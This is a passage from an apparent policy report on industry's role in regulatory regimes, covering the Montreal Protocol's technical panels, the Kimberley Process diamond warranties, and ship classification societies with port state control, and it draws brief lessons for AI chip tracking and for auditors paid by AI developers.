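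A less flattering study covers the years before the treaty. Producers who expect a limit have a reason to raise their output first, because cuts are easier to meet from a high starting point. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) found that world production of the two main CFCs fell by an average of 3.5% a year between 1974 and 1982, then grew by 6.15% a year from 1983 to 1987. At that rate, output in 1986, the treaty's baseline, would have been about 20% higher than in 1983, so a 50% cut from the 1986 level would be only a 40% cut from the 1983 level.

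Economic recovery could also have increased demand. Auffhammer and colleagues therefore modelled production in the United States and the rest of the world from 1958 to 1987, allowing for national income and oil prices. They concluded that strategic behaviour had raised total output. The evidence is fairly coarse because the last period covers only five years and company figures were confidential. It also cannot separate what companies wanted from what governments encouraged.

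### Methyl bromide

The system worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40% of the world total, and about half of that went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Governments added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992, when scientists were reporting record ozone losses, and their expert committee began to assess the alternatives.

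The committee had 65 members, including producers of methyl bromide who had no plans to sell a substitute. Manufacturers and many users pressed it to conclude that no alternatives existed, so its 1994 report was vague. In 1995 most members thought a 50% cut was feasible by 2001. Some thought only a few percent was possible, and others thought farmers could give up methyl bromide completely. TEAP then recommended a smaller committee and a check on whether its members represented companies that sold alternatives.

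By 1997 the committee considered a 75% cut feasible, over the industry's objections, and governments set 2005 as the phase-out date for industrial countries. A year later the committee reported alternatives for 95% of uses. But the 1997 agreement also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, on easier terms than those for CFCs. An exempt use of CFCs had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that going without it would cause a "significant market disruption" and that no affordable alternative was available.

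The United States asked for large methyl bromide exemptions for its growers. At a meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, its delegation warned that a refusal could break the fragile domestic coalition behind its international commitments. Gareau's *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance?* (2017) quotes an American environmental campaigner there pointing out that the committee had found inadequate support for two-thirds of the American request. Governments settled the matter in Montreal in March 2004. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, they set separate caps on the chemical's use and production and ordered a review of the committee's procedures. The United States received almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, and by 2009 it held more than 90% of all exemptions.

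Gareau argues that the treaty had moved from protecting society to protecting the market share of a few growers, and that industry filled the gaps left by scientific disagreement. The case fits the broader OECD definition of capture fairly well. The California Strawberry Commission also helped pay for economic studies that supported the exemptions, which is some evidence of deliberate effort. A rival analysis put the final cost to growers at a fraction of the figure in the American application.

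The committee's record complicates this argument. Its industry members seem to have weakened the 1994 report, which is evidence that an industry seat can slow a regime. But the committee later identified alternatives for nearly every use of methyl bromide, and the American government still pressed for exemptions. American growers could probably have obtained that support without a representative on the committee. Jonathan Banks, then its co-chair, pointed to a simpler difference from the CFC case, that methyl bromide producers made no alternatives and so had nothing to gain from a ban.

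The exemptions eventually ended. TEAP reports that the last request came in 2025, twenty years after the original deadline, by which time countries had phased out about 62,000 tonnes. Treating goods against pests before export remains exempt, and countries reported about 8,000 tonnes for this in 2024. The committee considers several alternatives at least as effective for routine treatment before shipping, and has suggested that governments might limit the exemption to pests under quarantine.

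### Unexpected emissions of CFC-11

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make insulating foam, had risen by roughly a quarter since about 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so someone was violating the treaty. Later measurements traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers told undercover campaigners that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

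Governments asked the panel to investigate the rise in CFC-11 emissions. TEAP (2019) compared the emissions with known stocks and past uses, and concluded that foam makers had probably gone back to newly produced CFC-11. Knowledge of the industry helped identify which uses could account for such large quantities. But the panel had no power to inspect factories, and the rise was discovered through air samples. Chinese authorities increased inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

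The episode shows that giving leading companies a seat can do only so much for compliance. Large producers had moved on to other chemicals and had good reason to want illegal competitors closed down. But the violations happened among smaller firms that no panel member could speak for, and air monitoring and national police work stopped them. One practical response is to test the foam. The foam committee lists existing Chinese and Japanese test standards, and countries are working on an international one.

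### The Kigali Amendment and the panel in 2026

The first substitutes for CFCs, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also destroyed ozone, though far less than CFCs did. The next, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. C2ES, an American climate research group, reviewed these transitions in 2015 to draw lessons for negotiations on HFCs. In October 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the treaty to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following three decades.

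The American industry alliance from 1986, since renamed, supported the amendment. So did Honeywell and Chemours, which held patents on the next generation of refrigerants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). This resembles the CFC case, but the commercial motive is clearer here because the companies were already selling the replacements. That motive does not show that they decided the outcome. India and several hot Gulf states secured a later schedule than other developing countries, largely because they were concerned about the cost and performance of air conditioning.

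Many HFOs could now be restricted because they fall under broad definitions of PFAS, a large group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. In 2026 a committee of the EU's chemicals agency issued a draft opinion in favour of restricting PFAS. TEAP has warned governments that possible bans are creating uncertainty and that some manufacturers are delaying investment. The warning is relevant to the treaty, and it also suits companies that make HFOs, several of which employ members of the panel or its committees. The conflict rules let readers see this connection, but readers cannot tell whether a panel without those members would have given the same advice.

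Companies have become less willing to support the work. More than 150 experts serve without pay, and panel members can spend up to half their working time on it. TEAP reports that some companies now refuse to pay for travel or give their staff time off for meetings, and that experienced members are retiring. The terms of nearly all members of the refrigeration committee end in December 2026. Online meetings save money, but the panel finds that they make it harder to build the trust that consensus depends on. It has asked governments to help find a lasting source of funds. Without one, the committees may come to rely on the companies with the most to gain from paying for a place.

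## Industry guarantees along a supply chain: conflict diamonds

The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, is a scheme to keep conflict diamonds, which rebels sell to pay for wars, out of legal trade. Governments certify rough stones that cross a border, and companies guarantee to one another that the stones they sell came through legal channels. Companies therefore do part of the policing themselves, whereas under the Montreal Protocol industry engineers advised governments on limits that their employers would have to meet. The diamond trade has no vote in the Kimberley Process, but its representatives wrote the rules for the companies' guarantees.

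The scheme takes effect through each country's own laws, not a treaty, and nobody signed its founding text, as the official Kimberley Process guide *Find answers to the big challenges we face* explains.

### Why the diamond trade feared a boycott

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Sierra Leone, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo paid for their wars partly with rough diamonds. Many of the stones lay in river gravel, where people could dig them out with hand tools, so whoever held the land could sell them. In June 1998 the UN Security Council banned imports of Angolan rough diamonds that lacked a government certificate, and in 2000 it did the same for Sierra Leone. Smugglers then took the stones out through Liberia and other countries.

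The campaign group Global Witness brought this trade to wide attention with a report at the end of 1998. Feldman's *Conflict Diamonds, International Trade Regulation, and the Nature of Law* describes the industry's reaction in unusual detail, but it draws on interviews with Cecilia Gardner, a lawyer for the American jewellery trade, and gives her the leading role.

Industry leaders insisted that rebels controlled less than 5% of the world market, but they remembered the campaign against fur, whose organisers claimed to have cut European sales by more than half between 1991 and 1999. Diamonds were at least as vulnerable to such a campaign, because Americans, the biggest buyers of diamond jewellery, mostly bought it as a token of love. One prominent dealer reputedly had nightmares about an advertisement ending with "amputation is forever", a reference to the Sierra Leonean rebels' practice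 of cutting off villagers' hands. In the summer of 2000, about 20 people demonstrated outside the jeweller Cartier in New York and made it clear that they could call for a boycott, though they did not do so.

African governments were also worried. Diamonds provided as much as 35% of Botswana's national income, and Botswana and Namibia each split their production equally with De Beers, which sold about 60% of the world's rough stones. In May 2000, a group of producing countries led by South Africa began meeting in Kimberley. In July, the diamond trade held a congress in Antwerp and founded the World Diamond Council (WDC) to represent it. The head of the manufacturers' association told the congress that the industry needed its own plan and should "not leave it to others who do not understand the industry".

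De Beers had a further reason to support certification. In 2000 it stopped buying stones on the open market, and a year later it began selling polished diamonds under its own brand. It could therefore promise customers conflict-free diamonds more easily than dealers who bought from many sources could. Certificates would also help African stones compete with Canadian stones from new mines, which people did not associate with war.

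### One parcel from mine to shop

Suppose diggers in Sierra Leone sell their finds to local dealers, and an exporter collects 1,000 carats, or 200 grams, to send to Antwerp. The exporter takes the parcel to a government office. Under the Kimberley Process's founding text, adopted in November 2002, the office issues a numbered, hard-to-forge certificate that lists the country of origin, weight, value, exporter and importer. The stones then travel in a tamper-resistant container.

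This first link is the weakest, because no practical test can show where a diamond came from. The official must rely on the dealer's paperwork, even if the dealer has added stones from a rebel-held area or a neighbouring country. Each government designs its own controls between the mine and the export office. The founding text only encourages governments to route cash purchases through banks and to tell each other where rebels are mining. Any scheme that tracks goods through paperwork, including proposals to track AI chips from factory to data centre, needs some way to check that the first entry is true.

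In Antwerp the importer must present the container and certificate to an official authority. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) lets the authority open every container or select some according to risk. The authority has ten working days to confirm a valid shipment, and it must detain one that has a broken seal or doesn't match its certificate. Under the founding text, the importing country should also confirm receipt, so that Sierra Leone can see that 1,000 carats arrived. These checks can catch a forged certificate or a parcel switched on the way, but not smuggled stones for which a careless or corrupt official issued a genuine certificate.

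Dealers in Antwerp then sort the stones by size and quality and mix them with others. To send some to India for polishing, a dealer needs a new certificate, which may describe the parcel as of mixed origin without naming the countries. The dealer must first prove that the stones entered the EU legally. If the dealer belongs to a trade body on an official EU list, EU law allows the authority to accept the dealer's own signed declaration as conclusive evidence.

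To join the list, a trade body must require its members to buy only from legitimate sources, put a written guarantee on every invoice for rough stones, keep records for three years and hire an independent auditor to check them. It must also expel any member that seriously breaks these rules and make the expulsion public.

Government controls end once a stone is cut. From there to the jeweller's shop, the only guarantee specific to conflict diamonds is the industry's System of Warranties, which also covers sales of rough stones within a country. Each seller writes on the invoice that the diamonds come "from legitimate sources not involved in funding conflict". In the original wording, sellers based this promise on personal knowledge, a supplier's written guarantee, or both. The jeweller therefore relies on the polisher, who relies on the dealer. If the first guarantee is false, later sellers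 can repeat it in good faith.

The WDC has since added human rights, labour rights, money laundering and corruption to the guarantee, according to its *System of Warranties*. Its *Introduction to SoW* (2023) allowed companies to keep using the old version until September 2024 for rough stones and September 2026 for other purchases. Its *SoW Step by Step Manual* (2024) tells companies to assess themselves every year and to record all the warranties they give and receive. *World Diamond Council's SoW Encourages Self-Regulation*, from India's gem export council (GJEPC), adds that a company's own auditor should reconcile the warranties once a year. The auditor can find missing documents but cannot detect a smuggled stone whose documents are complete.

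Critics and officials disagree about how much auditing there is. In *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, the Belgian research group IPIS and several campaign groups object that the scheme does not require companies to undergo independent audits or publish the results. Ahmed bin Sulayem, who chaired the Kimberley Process in 2025, replies in *Indispensable integrity* that this misrepresents the system, because traders who fail to pass on a warranty face expulsion from the diamond exchanges and legal action. But traders can be expelled only after someone detects the offence. Under the founding text, independent auditors were expected to verify the warranties, and the EU requires audits for members of its listed trade bodies, but the scheme does not require them for companies in general.

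The penalty could be severe. Dealers do much of their large-scale business in exchanges called bourses, and a bourse that expels a member for dishonesty alerts the others around the world. Feldman writes that expulsion practically ends a dealer's career. Few regulators have such a strong sanction, which is an advantage of involving the trade.

Governments inspect one another through review visits, but only if the host country agrees, and everyone involved is supposed to keep compliance matters confidential. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that many visits had become "tick-box" exercises.

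### How an industry without a vote shaped the rules

Governments, which the scheme calls participants, decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. The WDC and the Civil Society Coalition, an alliance of campaign and research groups, are observers and also contribute to working groups. The WDC provides technical and financial support as well, according to *World Diamond Council*, the Kimberley Process's official description of the trade body.

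Some of the industry's influence came from lobbying at home. In 1999 the American congressman Tony Hall proposed a certificate of origin for every imported diamond worth more than $100. Jewellers argued that dealers could not keep millions of certificates matched to stones they constantly sorted and mixed, and that nobody could check the certificates. The WDC hired a Washington law firm to lobby on the bill. By October 2001 Hall supported the industry's preferred system of certificates for sealed parcels and a chain of warranties after import. Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the UN, recorded that in December 2000 a law firm working for the WDC was already drafting model laws for other countries.

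The negotiations give stronger evidence of what a seat allowed. At talks in Luanda, Angola, Gardner spent 18 hours in a hotel lobby with a representative of the Antwerp dealers and a De Beers official, drafting the industry's commitments. Campaigners wanted the industry to pay for a board that could investigate and prosecute false warranties. The industry refused, and the governments adopted its draft as written. They also agreed that the main text would only refer to the draft, since the main text was meant for governments. The proposal for a board failed because the industry, which would have had to pay for it, wrote the draft.

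Responsibility for another omission is less clear. Campaigners asked for an independent secretariat with wide powers to monitor the trade and report statistics. The industry disliked the idea, but so did Angola, Sierra Leone and other governments with close and probably corrupt links to diamond companies. Russia, whose law treated information about its diamond industry as a trade secret, was the only country to oppose the secretariat openly. Botswana and South Africa, both close to De Beers, liked the idea, though South Africa seems to have expected to run the secretariat. Governments finally agreed to a small administrative office, and might well have done so even if no companies had taken part in the negotiations.

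The industry was also divided. In October 2002, just before governments met to approve the scheme, dealers from India, Israel and Belgium tried to reject the warranties they had accepted. The WDC's own president had been privately assuring industry leaders that "this will never happen". The head of an association of 10,000 American jewellers told manufacturers that they had to give warranties to sell to his members. An American official then warned the dealers, "If you do not do this, we will regulate you," and they gave way. Retailers, who would have suffered first from a boycott, had helped to force a rule on companies further from the public.

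The diamond trade may also have brought the United States into the scheme sooner. The Bush administration disliked trade restrictions and assumed business would too, until Gardner testified that jewellers wanted them. She also encouraged American officials to find a way to join without creating a new agency, and they realised existing export forms would be enough. Much of this happened in Washington, though, where she could have lobbied without an observer's seat at the international talks.

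Kantz concludes in *The Power of Socialization* that the diamond industry changed other negotiators' views during the talks, as well as its own. Kantz argues that the industry's economic position and its ability to frame the issue made this possible. Governments needed the cooperation of the people who sorted and traded the stones, so the industry would have had some of this influence even without a seat.

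### The scheme's record since 2003

States joined quickly. Representatives of 48 countries approved the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002. By April 2003 it had 55 participants, and the early members accounted for about 90% of the legal trade in rough diamonds. According to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026), it now has 60 participants covering 86 countries, with the EU counted as one participant.

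The main reason was probably the ban on trade with non-members, which resembles the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol. A country that stayed out would lose nearly all its legal customers. India threatened to challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization, but several governments, led by Canada, obtained an exemption in 2003. Governments enforced the ban, though the industry's support made it politically easier.

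It is much harder to show that the scheme reduced conflict. Bin Sulayem writes that conflict diamonds fell from between 4 and 15% of the world market to below 1%. SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013) reported that South Africa's mining minister likewise said 99% of traded diamonds were free of conflict. The wide range for the earlier period shows that the starting point was uncertain. The industry preferred the low end, which made the problem look small, while the high end makes the later fall look larger.

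The timing is a bigger problem. Sierra Leone's government declared its war over in January 2002. Angola's rebels signed a ceasefire that April, after the army killed their leader, Jonas Savimbi. The certificates came into use only in 2003. If an army recaptured rebel-held mines that produced 4% of the world's diamonds, the conflict share would fall by four percentage points even without certificates. Most of the early decline may have happened this way.

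Public pressure and UN sanctions may have reduced the rebels' income before 2003. But the EU's regulation stated in December 2002 that the sanctions had neither stopped the flow of conflict diamonds nor ended the wars. The new scheme may have made it harder for former rebels to return to the trade, but nobody can know how many would have tried without it.

Export bans imposed since 2003 provide a better test, because the certificates were already in use by then. The Kimberley Process has officially recognised conflict diamonds in only two countries since that year. It banned exports from Côte d'Ivoire in about the mid-2000s and from the Central African Republic in 2013. IPIS and its co-authors report that members stopped only a handful of shipments, so hundreds of thousands of carats still entered the market. The bans may have lowered the price smugglers received, but IPIS gives no prices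 that would show this. The Civil Society Coalition found that in the Central African Republic, an embargo without strong supporting measures encouraged smuggling and violence. The Kimberley Process readmitted the country in November 2024.

Trade statistics can reveal some smuggling. If a country mines 2 million carats, imports 1 million and exports 5 million, then 2 million carats must have come from old stocks or unrecorded sources. Comparing one country's exports with another's imports can also help, although the figures may differ innocently if a parcel leaves in December and arrives in January. Governments in the scheme punished one of their own members in 2004, when they removed the Republic of the Congo because it could not prove where its diamonds came from, according to doc.surf's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, an online encyclopaedia entry.

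Such checks depend on complete figures. The Civil Society Coalition complained in 2025 that some countries submitted no annual report, which left it without basic statistics. For 2025, the scheme received annual reports from 54 of its 60 participants. The scheme's monitoring group completed six reports on review visits in 2026. At that rate, covering every participant would take about a decade.

### Marange and the departure of campaign groups

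The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough stones that "rebel movements or their allies" use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The definition fitted Angola and Sierra Leone, but it excludes violence by a government's own forces.

A dispute over Zimbabwe's diamonds exposed this gap. From 2008, campaigners accused the country's security forces of severe human rights abuses in the Marange diamond fields and wanted the scheme to exclude the stones, but several governments considered them compliant. Skyjems' *Kimberley Process*, a trade reference page, recounts that the dispute contributed to Global Witness's departure in 2011. Global Witness had been one of the first two outside organisations that governments invited to the talks. The Canadian group IMPACT, formerly Partnership Africa Canada, left in 2017.

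Campaigners had never had a vote, so those who left lost access but no formal power. Their main influence in 2000 had come from threatening a boycott, which they could still do from outside the scheme. By staying, they risked lending their reputation to certificates that shops presented as proof of ethical origin. Other groups stayed in the Civil Society Coalition because they thought access to working groups and review visits was worth keeping.

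### Who blocked reform

Governments have tried repeatedly to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. In 2012 the scheme's American chair, Gillian Milovanovic, argued in *Kimberly Process* (2012) that it had to change with the market. A three-year review ended in New Delhi in 2019 with changes that IPIS called insignificant in *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019). The World Diamond Council also regretted the outcome and promised to keep pressing for a wider scope.

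The next attempt, at the Dubai plenary in November 2025, came closer. Governments considered a definition that would have covered militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. It would also have added "systematic or widespread violence" to the acts covered, wording the Civil Society Coalition had promoted for more than eight years. Kele Mafole, a WDC official, chaired the drafting group, and the Coalition thanked her for her patient work.

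The chair said that about 30 countries supported the proposal, including every African country present. *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025), in the American jewellery magazine JCK, reports that the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by states. African governments argued that covering state violence would threaten their sovereignty. Many delegates thought the EU's real concern was Russia, a major diamond producer that had invaded Ukraine. Hans Merket, a researcher in the Coalition, said the EU would never accept a new definition while the scheme certified Russian stones as conflict-free.

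The WDC blamed a small number of governments that "chose politics over people". The Coalition countered that "vetoes came from all sides". The Coalition's version is more convincing, because African governments would not accept the broader text and Western governments would not accept the narrower one.

The industry did not cause this deadlock, but it took a side on the wording. The WDC's president at the time, Feriel Zerouki, opposed the phrase "state actors" and preferred the UN term "non-state armed groups". Her wording would still have left out the abuses at Marange, and it avoided a quarrel with governments whose mines supply the trade. A trade body also risks little by publicly supporting reform if it expects somebody else to veto the result. Still, the WDC worked on the draft as well as issuing statements, and there is no sign that it wanted the talks to fail.

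Capture therefore explains the scheme's early design better than its later stagnation. In 2002 the industry kept out an enforcement board that could have punished false warranties. Since then, governments have protected their freedom of action, and the consensus rule has let a few of them keep the original definition.

Bin Sulayem defends the scheme by arguing that it was created only to stop rebels from financing wars, and that it did so. He considers slow decisions necessary to persuade sovereign governments to join, and the exclusion of state violence a political choice that better procedures could not change. He also sees national certification as a legal minimum that companies can supplement by investigating risks among their own suppliers. This last point is persuasive, since customs officers can seize a parcel and a voluntary company scheme cannot. His claim that the original mission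 succeeded is weaker, because the main wars ended before the certificates began and diamonds still got past the later embargoes.

The New Delhi plenary ended on 4 December 2026, again without a new definition. The WDC's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, had opened the meeting by asking for "a decision on two words" instead of another three-year review. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that VanderLinden did not say which governments had prevented agreement. The Coalition said members could not even agree to acknowledge concerns that diamonds were helping to finance Russia's war in Ukraine.

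Governments did agree on the secretariat's 2027 budget and on how to fund the secretariat until 2029, and they chose Armenia to lead the scheme in 2028. The secretariat had been seriously short of money earlier in the year. In GJEPC's *What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best*, VanderLinden credited Zerouki, by then the WDC's honorary president, and several participants with helping to solve the problem. Ghana chairs the scheme in 2027, and the WDC plans to ask it to reopen the talks on the definition.

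## Private inspectors acting for governments: ships and airlines

Members of the Kimberley Process inspect one another only if the host agrees. Merchant shipping is stricter. Private surveyors certify ships for governments, and officials in foreign ports can then board a ship to check the result. The airlines' own trade association runs a safety audit. In both industries, the company under inspection has usually paid the inspector, so a strict inspector may lose a customer.

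### What a classification society does

A merchant ship must follow the law of its flag state, the country where its owner has registered it. Treaties make the flag state responsible for the ship's safety and pollution controls. But a ship on Panama's register may never visit Panama, and few governments have surveyors in every major port. Most flag states therefore authorise private classification societies to survey ships against technical standards and issue certificates in the government's name.

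The societies are older than the treaties. The lawyer Vincent Power traces them to at least the mid-eighteenth century, and Lloyd's Register began in 1760 because London insurers wanted to know which ships were fit to cover. The societies still "class" ships under their own rules for hulls and machinery. A surveyor can often do this commercial work and the government's work on the same visit.

Suppose a Greek company orders a tanker from a Korean shipyard and registers it in Liberia. The classification society approves the drawings, and its surveyors check the steel and the welds during construction. After delivery they return every year, and every five years they carry out a much fuller survey, which includes measuring how far corrosion has thinned the steel. If they find a fault, they set a deadline for the repair, and the society can suspend the ship's class if the owner misses it. The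 owner pays for all of this, including the surveys the society carries out for Liberia.

Losing class can put a ship out of business. Insurers normally require a ship to stay in class, and banks make it a condition of their loans. Companies that hire ships want the certificate too, and ports expect to see the documents the society issues for the flag state. In the mid-1990s the tanker owners' association set two thresholds for a quality operator, according to INTERTANKO's *Consensus Building*: adequate insurance and adequate safety certification, which it linked to the major societies. A society can therefore impose a heavy penalty by withdrawing class, without going to court, as a diamond exchange can by expelling a dealer.

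### Port state control

A flag state earns fees from the ships on its register, and a strict one may lose ships to a competitor. Other countries therefore protect themselves from lax flag states through port state control. Their officials board foreign ships in harbour, check the certificates and look for faults. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, whether or not the flag state agrees.

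Nine regional agreements coordinate these inspections, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme. European governments set up the first agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), in 1982, after the tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025, a detention rate of 4.18%. Paris MoU members also banned 19 ships from their ports, mostly for repeated detentions in recent years.

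The Paris MoU ranks flags by their detentions over three years. It treats a 7% detention rate as the most it will tolerate and allows for chance, so that a small register does not fail because of one or two bad ships. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

where N is the number of inspections. Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections between 2023 and 2025, which gives a limit of about 15 detentions. They had 44. Norway's ships had 23 detentions in 1,742 inspections, a rate of 1.3%.

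Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run open registers, which accept ships from owners all over the world. Ships under their flags accounted for about a third of the inspections, and all three countries are on the white list of best performers. Open registers are therefore not always lax, but the standard for the white list is fairly lenient. Panama qualified even though its detention rate was 5.9% and the Paris MoU banned seven ships under its flag in those three years.

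Flag states have a commercial reason to care about the lists. Ships with a low-risk profile face fewer inspections, and a ship qualifies only if its flag state is on the white list and has undergone an audit by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping body. The Paris MoU also ranks classification societies, and the latest rankings have counted towards ships' risk profiles since July 2026, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. The insurer Steamship Mutual also pointed its members to the rankings that month in *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026).

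Detention rates are a less reliable guide to trends in safety. The Paris rate has stayed well above its pre-pandemic level, while Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* shows a record 35,546 inspections and a falling rate. Officials choose many of the ships they board according to risk, so the rate can change with their targeting and strictness as well as with the condition of the ships.

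### Mitchell's study of oil pollution

The best evidence that this system can change behaviour comes from oil tankers. In *Regime Design Matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared two rules that governments had adopted to reduce oil pollution from tankers. One limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and the other required it to carry equipment that reduced the need to discharge any.

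An empty tanker needs extra weight, called ballast, to stay stable. Until the 1950s, tankers filled some of their cargo tanks with seawater after a delivery and washed out the others. The water mixed with oil clinging to the tank walls, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before reaching the next port. The clinging oil came to about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage (Mitchell 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*). Tankers were discharging a million tons or more each year, twice as much as accidents released. The damage grew after 1945 because tankers had begun to carry mostly crude oil, which lasts longer in the sea than refined products (U.S. Naval Institute 1991).

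Governments agreed on three limits, now part of the pollution treaty MARPOL. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge had to leave no visible trace. Farther out, a tanker could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, it could release no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a tanker with a capacity of 100,000 tons, the voyage limit was less than 7 tons, compared with the usual discharge of 400.

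The oil industry had helped to propose these limits and preferred them to compulsory equipment. Oil companies especially liked the third one because it forced independent tanker owners to save oil that belonged to the companies. But the limits were hard to enforce. An aerial photograph of a slick might not prove how much oil a particular ship had released. In the open ocean, only the flag state could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit. Inspectors at oil-loading ports could detect a breach of the total limit, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oily water. But the oil-exporting countries that ran these ports had little reason to check, because the pollution usually reached other countries' beaches.

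Tankers widely broke the limits. In oil company surveys from the 1970s, which Mitchell's article used, average discharges were well above the legal total even on the companies' own ships, and far higher on independent tankers.

In 1978 governments added a rule on tanker equipment. Large tankers built before 1980 needed either separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater away from the cargo, or a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Tankers built from 1980 to 1982 needed separate ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

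The industry had good reason to resist the requirement for separate tanks. According to Mitchell, the tanks cost $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling under the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Most shipping states objected to the rule but accepted it, largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

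Yet by 1991 more than nine in ten large tankers in every age group had the equipment the treaty required of them. Owners complied better with this expensive equipment rule, which most shipping states opposed, than with a cheaper rule that the industry had helped to propose.

Mitchell explains that a captain could break a discharge limit alone, at night, on any voyage, but an owner who wanted a tanker without separate ballast tanks needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. None of them had much to gain from helping the owner save money, and each risked its reputation or its own money if something went wrong. The missing tanks would also be obvious on the drawings. The tank requirement therefore stopped most violations before the ship sailed, and it cost governments little because they could rely on surveys that classification societies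 already carried out.

The threat of detention in port was a second check. Port officials could detain a ship without asking its flag state to prosecute, and detention was more likely and far more expensive than a typical fine for a discharge.

Mitchell argues that the design of the rules must explain the difference, because both rules applied to the same countries in the same years and owners could save money by breaking either one. This comparison is stronger than most in the field. Industry capture also does not easily explain the result, since the industry resisted the rule that it later paid for and obeyed.

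The study does not measure what the private inspectors contributed, because the equipment rule was also easier for port officials to enforce. Mitchell later warned in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006) that the nature of a problem affects both the rules governments choose and how well people follow them. Governments can require only equipment that already exists, and a steel tank is much easier to inspect than a discharge at sea. Crews may also not use the equipment properly, so near-perfect compliance with the rule does not mean that oil pollution fell by the same proportion.

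### When the owner pays the inspector

Some defects, such as a missing ballast tank, are easy to see, but surveyors have to use judgement about corrosion. A surveyor may have to decide whether a thin steel plate will last another year, knowing that a repair could cost the customer millions and that other classification societies would welcome the business. Devanney (2006), an engineer with experience of running tankers, argues in *The Tankship Tromedy* that owners who choose and pay both the society and the flag state are in effect hiring their own regulators. Auditors hired by AI developers would face the same conflict of interest.

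Two accidents brought the problem to public attention. In December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker under Malta's flag, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian society RINA had taken over from another society in 1998 and certified the ship. French courts convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total of causing pollution through negligence. Total had also approved the ship after its own checks. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

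In November 2002 the Prestige, a 26-year-old Bahamas-flagged tanker, broke up off north-western Spain and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had carried out a full survey of the ship in 2001 and an annual survey in May 2002. Spain sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion and lost, because the appeals court found too little evidence that ABS had acted recklessly.

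Neither case proves that the fee caused a poor survey, since honest surveyors can miss corrosion inside a ballast tank, especially on an old ship. But the cases showed how little money a society risked. It might earn a modest fee from a survey, while coastal communities could lose hundreds of millions if the ship sank.

The European Union tightened its rules on societies in 2001 and again in 2009. The European Commission now assesses the societies that member states use and can fine them or withdraw their recognition. If a government has to pay damages because of a society's negligence, it can recover at least part of the money from the society. When a ship changes society, the old one must hand over its records, and the new one must make sure the owner has completed any overdue surveys. This makes it harder for owners to avoid expensive repairs by switching societies. The EU and the IMO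 also sped up the removal of single-hull tankers, so the industry eventually had to accept the double hulls it had avoided in 1978.

After these reforms, the owner still paid the classification society. A flag state could instead choose the surveyor itself and charge all owners a levy to pay for the surveys, but owners who disliked the result could move their ships to another flag.

The published rankings give societies another reason to be careful. In these rankings, the Paris MoU counts only detentions that its officials link to the society's own work, such as when the society's surveyors should have found a serious fault. Officials made this link in about 100 of the 688 detentions in 2025. The table shows selected societies for 2023 to 2025.

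| Classification society | Inspections | Detentions linked to its work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| DNV (Norway) | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| Lloyd's Register (UK) | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% |
| Bureau Veritas (France) | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% |
| RINA (Italy) | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (Japan) | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% |
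| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |
| Others grouped together | 342 | 35 | 10.2% |

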